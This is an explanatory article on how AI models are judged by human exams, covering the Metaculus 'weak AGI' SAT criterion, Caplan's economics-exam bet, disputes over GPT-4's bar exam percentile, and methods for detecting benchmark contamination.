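The system also had to be "unified", able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This would exclude a set of programs like Arai's, each specialised in one subject. According to the question, all four tests are easy for a typical college-educated person, which is odd for the SAT criterion, since about three-quarters of students score below the 75th percentile.

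The SAT criterion is much more specific than "credibly well". It equates a score of 600 with the 75th percentile of "human students" in 2016, without specifying which students. The percentile of a 600 depends on the reference group, but GPT-4's 700 is well above 600, so this ambiguity matters little for the leading models.

The system must also work from images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. It may be trained on other mathematics problems as long as they are "arguably distinct" from SAT questions.

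### Why nobody could check the ten-exam rule

The limit on training data is sensible because students usually prepare with a handful of practice papers, and a system that needed thousands would have learned very differently. Some forecasters think that needing so much data is evidence that a system isn't general.

But an outsider can't check the rule for a model trained on web text when its developer doesn't publish the text. Anyone can test whether the model scores 600 by giving it an old SAT paper, but finding out what it was trained on requires the developer's records. Even those might not show whether the model meets the rule, because SAT questions turn up on revision sites and forums, often one at a time and reworded. Somebody would have to decide whether 500 scattered questions count as several exams or none, and how different a reworded question has to be before it no longer counts.

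Traders on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* made a more practical objection. One guessed that all current language models had SAT questions in their training data, and that no company would remove them just to meet Metaculus's terms. If so, a model could answer every SAT question correctly and still fail the criterion.

An SAT paper written after the model was trained would avoid the usual contamination problem, but it wouldn't meet these terms, because the question requires an exam from about 2015 to 2020. The rule also limits what the model may have seen before, whichever paper it takes. Under these terms, contamination would disqualify a result even if a strong model would have reached 600 without it.

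Removing the rule would make the question easier to settle, but it would also change the event people had been forecasting. Someone who chose a late date because companies were unlikely to exclude SAT papers would lose points for taking the rule into account.

A developer's "confident credible statement" can be enough to resolve the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. They could interpret "less than ten SAT exams" generously, so forecasters also have to guess how strict the three will be.

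### Whether forecasters read the terms

The median date has moved later while AI has improved. In late October 2025 the question's page gave 17 October 2027, about 24 months away. In late July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions gave 23 August 2028, about 25 months away.

A forecast date can keep moving later like this without anyone being careless. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance each month that someone will demonstrate a system that passes all four tests. The chance that nobody has done so after n months is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 23 months, the forecaster's median. If a month passes without a demonstration and the forecaster still believes in the 3%, the median moves a month later. People might forecast this way if they think the abilities exist, or nearly do, and are waiting for somebody to run the tests.

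Critics suspect that many forecasters instead give a date for whatever the title's "weakly general AI" means to them. They argue that anyone who took the ten-exam rule literally would expect a much later date. The Turing test is another obstacle, because a judge could expose most chatbots by asking for instructions for a chemical weapon, which they would refuse to give. To pass the test, a company would have to build a system that passes as human, and it may have no reason to do so.

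Anthony's question page, where users can list and vote on factors that would change the date, provides some evidence for the critics. In October 2025 the leading factors included a Chinese war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid and, apparently as a joke, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. None mentioned the SAT or any of the other three tests. But the list was short, few people voted on it, and someone could read the terms closely without contributing to it. The forecasts were also widely spread. When 1,516 people had taken part, Metaculus showed a median of November 2027, with the middle half of the probability between December 2025 and June 2032.

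The best defence of the question is that if it had simply asked when AI would be "general", two people could watch the same system and disagree about who had won. Requiring four very different tests also makes it hard for a narrow program to pass. Critics reply that all four are short tasks, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do most office jobs. That is a fair objection to calling such a system generally intelligent, but the forecast can still be scored. The ten-exam rule is a much bigger obstacle to scoring it.

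### How Caplan came to bet on his own exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, judged AI more simply, by marking its exam himself. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan describes giving ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. He had predicted a C−, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without understanding much. ChatGPT got 31 out of 100, a D.

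Caplan took this as a sign that enthusiasts were picking out AI's best answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared his reaction to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games out of ten. Matthew Barnett recounts this exchange in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and explains that he was surprised too, since ten years earlier programs could hardly produce a coherent answer. Barnett, who then worked at Epoch AI, offered Caplan a bet.

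In *AI Bet!*, Caplan agrees to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI may attempt each exam only once, and Caplan will mark its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six exams, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.

Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023. Under the terms, Caplan "owes Matthew $500" if the AI succeeds. Presumably Caplan would also return Barnett's stake, although the terms don't mention this, because otherwise Barnett could only break even.

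Caplan argued from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. He thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. A reader replied that someone who always predicts failure will be right about 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world. Base rates are a reasonable starting point, but Caplan gave little weight to how quickly language models had been improving.

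### From a D to an A in about two months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett separately gave GPT-4 the exam once and marked the answers himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. He scored it 66, also an A.

| Question (maximum marks) | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Barnett |
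|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
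| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

The two GPT-4 totals are 7 marks apart, but the marks on individual questions differ by 31 in all. This is partly because GPT-4 gave different answers, such as on the credit question, where it chose "false" in Gray's run and "true" in Barnett's. The markers probably also differed in strictness. On the minimum wage question, GPT-4 confused a change in demand with a change in the amount of labour employers buy at a lower wage in both runs. Caplan took off 3 marks and called the answer he marked almost perfect. Barnett took off 12, though he also found fault with other parts of the answer he marked.

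Caplan's grade boundaries were generous, with an A starting at 60. He also gave GPT-4 full marks on both questions about what a particular author had written, where having read a huge amount of text clearly helps. Replacing those two marks with its average on the other four true-or-false questions lowers its total from 73 to 63.5, which is still narrowly an A.

The mechanics question shows why it is hard to mark essays objectively. The question is whether wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing mechanics without improving their work. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics. In Barnett's run GPT-4 answered no, partly because a cheap and easy licence might not keep many people out. Barnett gave the answer 2 out of 10. A reader objected that "definitely" is too strong for this reason, and a student might reasonably make the same complaint.

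### Testing GPT-4 on a new exam

Caplan suspected at first that his blog post was in GPT-4's training data. In January he had published the exam, his model answers and his comments on ChatGPT's mistakes, so anyone training a model on recent web pages could have included them. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data.

He then gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, which had no earlier papers for a model to have learned from. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023), published on 3 April, reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. GPT-4 got full marks on a question that asks how large a population must be before strict measures against a pandemic do more harm than good. The measures save 800,000 years of life but reduce everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year, so the answer is 800,000 / 0.01, or 80 million people.

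This is good evidence that the first A didn't depend on a leaked answer key. It is weaker evidence of ability in economics generally, because several questions ask about Caplan's own views or arguments he had already published. On another question, GPT-4 lost marks partly for not saying that the point of a universal basic income experiment is to convince supporters of the policy that they are wrong. Some readers thought Caplan was marking it down for disagreeing with his politics.

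Other economists' exams could produce very different results. In *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), posted a day or so later, a lecturer at the University of Rochester reported that ChatGPT had scored zero on nine questions from his recent final exams. When a reader put the same questions to GPT-4, it scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. GPT-4 therefore got 82% from Caplan, whose exams Barnett had bet on, and 4% from another economist in the same week. The questions and the markers both differed, so it's unclear from the two scores how much each contributed to the gap.

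### What GPT-4's A did to the odds

Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he didn't concede. One A isn't five out of six. If an AI has the same chance p of an A on each exam, independently of the others, Barnett's chance of winning is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

Caplan had thought an even mix of As and Bs plausible by 2029. With p = 0.5, the formula gives Barnett an 11% chance. Within three months, after seeing GPT-4's result, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15%, close to the chance his earlier view had implied for Barnett. That corresponds to p of about 0.9. Results on the real exams wouldn't be fully independent, since one marker sets all six and an AI that struggles with his style of question might do badly on several.

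In early 2025 a prediction market gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a list of related questions on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. That page is about another bet, in which Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu predicted slower AI progress. One of them admitted there that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that extrapolating past trends would have shown they were likely to lose. Barnett was in a better position against Caplan, but he too could misjudge written terms.

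Caplan tends to insist on the exact terms of a bet. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, Caplan (2016) refused to pay "a minute before" it officially left. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) describes more than 20 public bets without a loss, and quotes his promise to admit defeat and pay promptly when he loses. Under the terms of the AI bet, he can wait until January 2029 to give the six exams.

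### Marking and contamination in the two forecasts

The bet is easier to settle than the weakly general AI question because nobody needs to know what is in a company's training data. Barnett picks a model, Caplan marks six papers, and they count the As. But Caplan sets the exams, decides what counts as a good answer, knows which paper is the AI's and keeps the money if the AI fails. He has so far published results that count against him, which is reassuring, but a narrow miss in 2029 would favour him and so be harder to trust than the As he gave GPT-4.

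Barnett can appeal if he suspects a flawed exam or unfair marking. The judge is Tabarrok, whose praise of AI prompted the first test, or another economist whom Barnett and Caplan both accept. The judge can throw out the exam and replace it with the next most recent one, but can't change a mark. If the judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his $500 back.

SAT criteria that use a multiple-choice paper and a fixed score, such as 600, avoid most of this. Two people marking the same answer sheet should get the same total, whatever they think of the candidate's politics. The Metaculus question is harder to settle because it adds a condition about training data, which a marker can't check from an answer sheet.

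The terms of Caplan's bet don't cover training data or web search, so an AI that had seen an exam and its model answers could use them without breaking any rule. One reader reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, found Caplan's post with the answer of 80 million, but did its own calculation and got it wrong. A better model might use the posted answer. Using the most recent midterms reduces the risk, but each successful appeal brings in an older paper that has had longer to circulate. Caplan can prevent much of the problem by keeping his new exams and answers off the internet until the AI has taken them.

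## GPT-4's exam results and what its percentiles meant

GPT-4 had convinced another sceptic, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, months before it got an A from Caplan. In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass Advanced Placement (AP) Biology. AP exams test American high-school students on university-level material, with grades from 1 to 5. Gates wanted the model to answer questions that OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it for, and he picked biology because he thought the exam demands critical thinking as well as facts. He expected this to take two or three years.

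OpenAI's staff came back that September. According to Gates's *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), their model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote outstanding answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the test a 5. Gates called this the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which he first saw in 1980. In a 2025 podcast by Microsoft Research, he remembered the wait as about six months and attributed the one wrong answer to a weakness in mathematics. By either account, OpenAI took at least a year and a half less than he had forecast.

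Gates doesn't say which paper the model took, or how anyone checked that the questions were new to it. OpenAI later published a very similar result, with 58 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, 85% of the marks on the written questions and again a 5 overall. The previous model, GPT-3.5, got a 4, so OpenAI may have been closer to the goal than Gates realised when he set it.

### How OpenAI gave GPT-4 the exams

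OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) lists results on 34 exams and contests. OpenAI staff ran all but one of them, using the most recent official papers they could find in public or practice papers from study books they had bought. Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and computing, ran the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States.

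Each multiple-choice prompt began with several solved and explained questions from a similar exam. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose a letter. OpenAI's staff had two papers for most exams. They adjusted their method on the first, then tested GPT-4 once on the second to get the published score.

GPT-4 answered each written question only once. OpenAI had the formal essays graded by one or two contractors with experience of marking such essays, and graded the other written answers itself against the official rubrics. It ran the written questions on an unfinished version of the model from 23 February and the multiple-choice questions on a version from 1 March.

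OpenAI then converted raw marks to scaled scores, using the best approximations it could find. For the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate schools, the formula was

scaled score = 130 + 40 × (share of questions right)

GPT-4 got 33 of 40 questions right on the mathematics section, which converts to a score of 163 (130 + 40 × 0.825). For the SAT, OpenAI used the conversion chart of one sample test, copied from a test-preparation site. For AP exams, it used a study site's score calculators, which were based on marking guidelines from 2019 and 2020.

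Finally, OpenAI converted each score to a percentile using the latest published distribution for that exam. AP grades are so coarse that OpenAI had to give a range. About 15% of AP Biology candidates get a 5, so a 5 could mean anything from the 85th percentile to the 100th.

| Exam | GPT-4 (percentile) | GPT-3.5 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 710 of 800 (93rd) | 670 (87th) |
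| SAT mathematics | 700 of 800 (89th) | 590 (70th) |
| GRE verbal | 169 of 170 (99th) | 154 (63rd) |
| GRE mathematics | 163 of 170 (80th) | 147 (25th) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Biology | 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) |
| AP Chemistry | 4 (71st–88th) | 2 (22nd–46th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
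| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) | 30 (4th–8th) |
| Codeforces programming contests | rating 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (90th) | 213 (10th) |

These scores are out of date. GPT-5.2 earned full marks on Tokyo's mathematics papers in 2026, which is far beyond anything in the table, and the weak rows don't show what current models can do. The table still matters because people quoted its percentiles so widely, and because it shows how much work goes into producing a percentile.

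Percentiles from different exams aren't comparable, since each exam has its own reference group. GPT-4 got a 4 in both chemistry and calculus, but its calculus percentile is much lower because about 41% of the students who take that exam get a 5.

### The weak results

The AMC 10 is a contest for students up to tenth grade, with 25 questions and five options for each. A right answer earns 6 points, so GPT-4's score of 30 means it got five questions right, the average for random guessing. Each question left blank earns 1.5 points, so a blank paper would have scored 37.5. GPT-3.5 got one more question right than GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

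OpenAI calculated an average rating of 392 for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, using simulated runs of ten recent contests. The average doesn't describe GPT-4's individual results well, because it solved nothing in about half of the runs, which gave it a rating of 0, but reached about 1300 in its best contest.

In AP English Literature, GPT-4 got 73% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 39% of the marks for essays. It did well on some other long answers, earning 95% of the written marks in US history. On both AP English exams and GRE writing, GPT-4 got the same grade as GPT-3.5.

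### What training on human feedback changed

After the initial training on text, OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on people's judgements of its answers. To test whether this affected its exam scores, OpenAI gave the model the multiple-choice questions before and after the extra training. It averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from the initial training.

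Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. With the extra training, GPT-4's correct answers rose from 35 to 43 out of 60 in chemistry and fell from 27 to 23 out of 30 in microeconomics. Some of this may be chance. OpenAI didn't compare results on written questions, because a model without the extra training is worse at following instructions and would have been at a disadvantage.

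The finding covers only one kind of training in early 2023. Other training after the initial stage could still help, and the training in long reasoning that OpenAI later gave o1 probably did.

### One bar exam score and four ranks

GPT-4's bar exam result got the most attention, because OpenAI put it in the top 10% of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, used by many American states, has 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written tasks. Each half is worth 200 points, and most of these states require a total of 270 to pass. GPT-4 got 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

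Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, thought GPT-4's percentile rank on the bar exam looked odd. GPT-4 ranked 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on that exam, but 48 points above it on the LSAT, the entrance test for law schools. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 had not improved on GPT-3.5 in the other writing exams.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the figure. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. But the team that ran the test, led by the law professor Daniel Katz, had written in a footnote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". The best-known charts online come from Illinois, which published them for its own similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the chart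 for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

February is an unusual month to choose. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of the February candidates are people who failed then. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, compared with 282 on a July chart. Martínez therefore worked out GPT-4's rank in other groups:

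| Reference group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. No chart exists for the other two groups, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and estimated the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35. First-time candidates average 287.6, so GPT-4's score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above their average. On a bell curve, 62% of people score below that point.

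To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, about 31% of first-time candidates. Of the remaining 69%, the share below GPT-4 is

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

Martínez's abstract puts a score of 298 at the 48th percentile, and news reports repeated that figure. But his table gives the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the correct figure for 298 is the 45th.

The 15th percentile for essays is less certain. Martínez calculated it by assuming that everyone who scored below 135 on the essays failed the whole exam, which he admits is implausible. Some people pass with essay scores below that because they do well on the multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4's true percentile is probably a little higher.

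In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argues that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Either is better than a group made up largely of people who had already failed. But Martínez also points out that lawyers' bar scores may not reflect their best work, because a candidate gains almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark.

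The correction leaves most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 in place. GPT-3.5's rank also falls, from the 10th percentile to the 2nd when it is compared with first-time candidates, so GPT-4 is still 60 percentile points ahead.

### The dispute over the essay marks

Martínez reran the multiple-choice half 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, close to the 75.7% the original team had reported. He did not repeat the essays, but he doubted their marks.

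Official markers use a detailed guide for each question and train together by grading the same 30 anonymous essays until they agree. Katz's team were lawyers without this training. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from successful candidates in Maryland, which doesn't publish the samples' scores. But the team also sent essays to independent lawyers without identifying the author, and these lawyers gave marks at least as high as the team's.

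If the essays deserved 9 points fewer, they would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates. GPT-4 would still have passed unless its score was more than 28 points too high.

Katz's team had already written that their marks were unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed, because they had relied on several reviewers and the states' own sample answers. Martínez agrees that the marks would have to be wildly inaccurate to change that conclusion. This defence doesn't address OpenAI's headline claim that GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile. Fast Company Middle East reported in *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

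### Other choices that move a score

Changing the prompt alone can shift GPT-4's bar exam rank by more than 20 percentile points. When Martínez simply asked it to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right, which put it at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates. When he told it that it was taking the bar exam and included solved examples, it got 79.5% right, which put it at the 87th percentile.

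Seeing images affected GPT-4's scores on some exams. On GRE mathematics, it scored 163 (80th percentile) with the diagrams and 157 (62nd percentile) without them. For written questions, OpenAI's staff described the diagrams in words, so a person had already interpreted part of the question. Clark and Etzioni had ruled out this kind of help by insisting that programs take exams exactly as written.

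Extra attempts also help. OpenAI allowed GPT-4 ten attempts at each Codeforces problem. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) objects that Katz's team presented only GPT-4's best performances. This doesn't seem to have inflated the multiple-choice result, because Martínez averaged all of the team's runs and got the 75.7% they had published.

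Exams also limit the candidate's time and tools. Candidates get 12 hours for the bar exam, but GPT-4 finished it in six minutes, according to David Alexander's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (2024). That speed is ordinary for a computer, so the time limit doesn't test anything when GPT-4 takes the exam. Candidates also can't bring in books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes an open-book exam because it absorbed so much text in training. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* says more generally that schools disqualify cheats whatever they score, because a score is useful only for what people can infer from it about the candidate.

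A correct score can become misleading when another paper reports it. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) compares GPT-4 with a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and lists GPT-4 at 88.75% and 87.5% on the two halves of the SAT. These figures are its scores of 710 and 700 divided by 800. The scale for each half starts at 200, so the same method would give 25% to a student with the lowest possible score. GPT-4o's figures of 90.91% and 87.04% must have been calculated differently, because SAT scores go up in tens and no such score divided by 800 gives either figure. They match 60 right answers out of 66 and 47 out of 54. The paper is therefore comparing a share of right answers with a rescaled score when it puts GPT-4o slightly behind GPT-4 in mathematics.

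### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think GPT-4's exam scores would have told us very little even if OpenAI had chosen the right reference group and trained its markers properly. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they call the scores the wrong answer to the wrong question. They call the answer wrong because they suspect GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in training, though probably not those in the bar exam. The question they object to is how a model compares with people on a professional exam.

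They point out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam works for people because those who learn to reason through its questions can use the same skill at work. A language model has read so many similar questions that it may answer them with much shallower reasoning, which could fail when a case involves a new technology or a recent court ruling. They cite the linguist Emily Bender, who describes this as a lack of construct validity when machines take tests designed for humans.

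Professional exams also reward subject knowledge more than practical skill, because practical skill is hard to test in a standardised way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this favours language models, which are especially good at recalling facts. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, draws a similar lesson from a review of AI in law that Kapoor co-wrote, which found that the abilities with the most impact are the hardest to measure.

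Martínez's figures fit the argument, because GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice questions than on the essays, which he considers closer to lawyers' actual work. But the essays are exam questions too, so a low rank on them is only indirect evidence about legal work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather test models on real tasks, such as explaining a jargon-filled paper to someone from another field. Most of all, they want studies of professionals who use AI in their jobs. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI describes a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors working alone were right about 75% of the time and ChatGPT alone about 90%, but doctors who used ChatGPT reached only 80%. Nobody could have predicted the last figure from the model's own score. Bubeck also considers the US medical licensing exam a great test for people but not for AI.

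### The case for publishing exam scores anyway

Exam scores are more useful for comparing one model with another than for comparing a model with people. When two models answer the same questions, asked in the same way, a badly chosen reference group doesn't affect which one gets more right. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 was about 17% behind human candidates on the multiple-choice questions. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 158 on that half of the exam, where first-time candidates average 143.8. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an interview about the bar exam study, calls the result a "vivid illustration" of how quickly language models were advancing. The evidence supports this claim, which is more modest than ranking GPT-4 among lawyers. OpenAI's test of human feedback also compared one model with another.

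Exams also have the advantage that AI companies don't write the questions. A company that designs its own test can choose tasks that suit its model, but OpenAI had to report a 2 in both AP English exams and a lower score on AMC 10 than a blank paper would get. A careful reader could see how uneven GPT-4 was, because the same table of 34 results included a near-perfect score in GRE verbal. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most people never saw the table and heard only about the bar exam.

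*GPT takes the SAT* (2024) gives GPT-4 SAT papers from different years to test whether the exam has become easier. A drop in students' scores could mean a harder paper or weaker students, but a single version of GPT-4 has the same ability throughout, so a change in its score should reflect the paper's difficulty. This works only if GPT-4's training data didn't help it more with some papers than others, because a paper included in that data would look easier than it is.

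## How contamination of exam questions is measured

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't look up which SAT papers it contained. With most leading models, they have to infer contamination from how the model behaves. Their findings also depend on what they count as a model having seen a question.

### Cheating or revision

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after exact copies of the exam questions are deleted from the training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions and text written by other models can still lead a model to the right answer. A model may also have trained on thousands of other questions of the same type.

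With a student, we would call some of this cheating and some of it revision:

| What the student or model has seen | Cheating or revision? |
|---|---|
| The exam's own questions | Cheating if the paper was still secret, revision if it was a published past paper |
| Reworded copies | Cheating if they came from someone who had seen the secret paper, revision if they came from a practice book |
| Solutions | Cheating with a leaked answer key, revision with model answers to old papers |
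| Many questions of the same type | Revision |

Schools set new exam papers so that pupils won't have seen the questions beforehand. Researchers often test a model on a paper that has been public for years, so the model may have been trained on that same paper. Even if nobody intended this, the score is no easier to interpret than that of a pupil who cheated by seeing the paper in advance.

Developers often deliberately train models on questions of the same type as those in a test. GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 primary-school word problems, divided into a training set and a test set. OpenAI included parts of the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K as between the score of a model new to the test and that of one fully tuned for it. Metaculus tried to rule out this sort of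 preparation by limiting training to fewer than ten SAT exams.

### Searching the training data for copies

OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data directly. Its staff removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question. If any string appeared in the training text, they flagged the question. They flagged none of the bar exam questions, 7% of those in SAT mathematics and 39% of those in the LSAT. They also calculated GPT-4's score without the flagged questions and published the lower of the two scores, which for SAT mathematics was 700 instead of 710.

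The method misses a question if somebody has reworded it or changed its numbers. It can also flag questions that were not in GPT-4's training data, because it ignores the answers and counts a match with the accompanying passage. Matches with passages probably explain why OpenAI flagged 45 of the 55 multiple-choice questions in AP English Literature, an exam about passages from published books.

### What a leak adds to the score

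Suppose 30% of an exam's questions are in a model's training data. The model gets 95% of those right and 80% of the others. Its overall score is

0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 80 = 84.5%

The model scores 80% on the clean questions alone, so the leak seems to have added 4.5 points. But this assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. If they are easier, and the model would have got 90% of them right without seeing them first, its fair score is 83% and the leak added 1.5 points. If they are harder, and it would have got 65% right, its fair score is 75.5% and the leak added 9 points.

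The results that OpenAI published for multiple-choice questions show that this matters in practice:

| Exam | Questions flagged | GPT-4's score on flagged questions | GPT-4's score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| LSAT | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE mathematics | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| AP World History | 27% | 100% | 93% |
| SAT mathematics | 7% | 100% | 87% |

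GPT-4 did much worse on the LSAT questions flagged as contaminated than on the rest. This is more likely because the flagged questions were harder than because GPT-4 had seen them before. Leaving them out would have raised its LSAT score from 163 to 169, and its rank from the 88th percentile to the 97th.

The clean questions are not necessarily typical of the exam. People may copy and discuss some kinds of question more than others, and a single well-known passage can cause several questions to be flagged together. The bias can go in either direction. A later search of another model's training data found copies of easy programming problems more often than copies of hard ones.

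OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the results overall, because removing the flagged questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them. This is a reasonable rough summary, but we can't tell from it how GPT-4 would have done on the flagged LSAT questions if it had never seen them. We can limit the possible effect for SAT mathematics, where only four of the 58 multiple-choice questions were flagged. Even if GPT-4 would otherwise have got all four wrong, its score on all 58 would have been 81% instead of 88%. This limit doesn't cover any copies that the search missed.

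### The same question in different words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 to find out how much text matching misses. The Allen Institute, which built Aristo, makes Olmo 3 and publishes its training data. The researchers looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even if the wording had little in common. For instance, one test question asks for a program that turns a nested list into a flat one, and the training data contained a program that does the same job with different names and a different method.

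The researchers first converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then used a language model to check whether the closest matches were equivalent. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first stage. They found an equivalent for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems.

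When Spiesberger and colleagues applied OpenAI's text matching to these equivalent pairs, it detected 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Seven methods combined, including those used for Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, detected only 11% and 0.6%. Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. Olmo's developers had missed these copies and have since dealt with them.

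Some developers now look for both kinds of copy. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a search for shared five-word phrases in the main training text and an embedding search in the later training data. An embedding search produces false alarms, because two questions can be about the same topic without having the same solution. Even among the closest matches in Olmo's data, 15 to 40% were not equivalent.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how much equivalents help. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Its score on the other half, which it had not seen in any form, rose from 66% to at least 86%. Its score on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, which suggests that it had learned how to do MuSR rather than how to reason about stories in general. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles,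 so they may have been too hard to show any improvement.

A more realistic amount of contamination had a smaller effect. The 10,000 training examples included four reworded copies of each question from one half of the test. Three small models trained on them scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version without copies got worse during training.

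Results differed on other benchmarks. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered the score. Reworded MBPP exercises, as real revision should, raised scores by 7 points on unseen MBPP questions and by 12 on a different programming test.

### Asking a model to finish the question

Anyone who can run a model can test whether it has memorised a question by giving it the beginning and checking whether it recites the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

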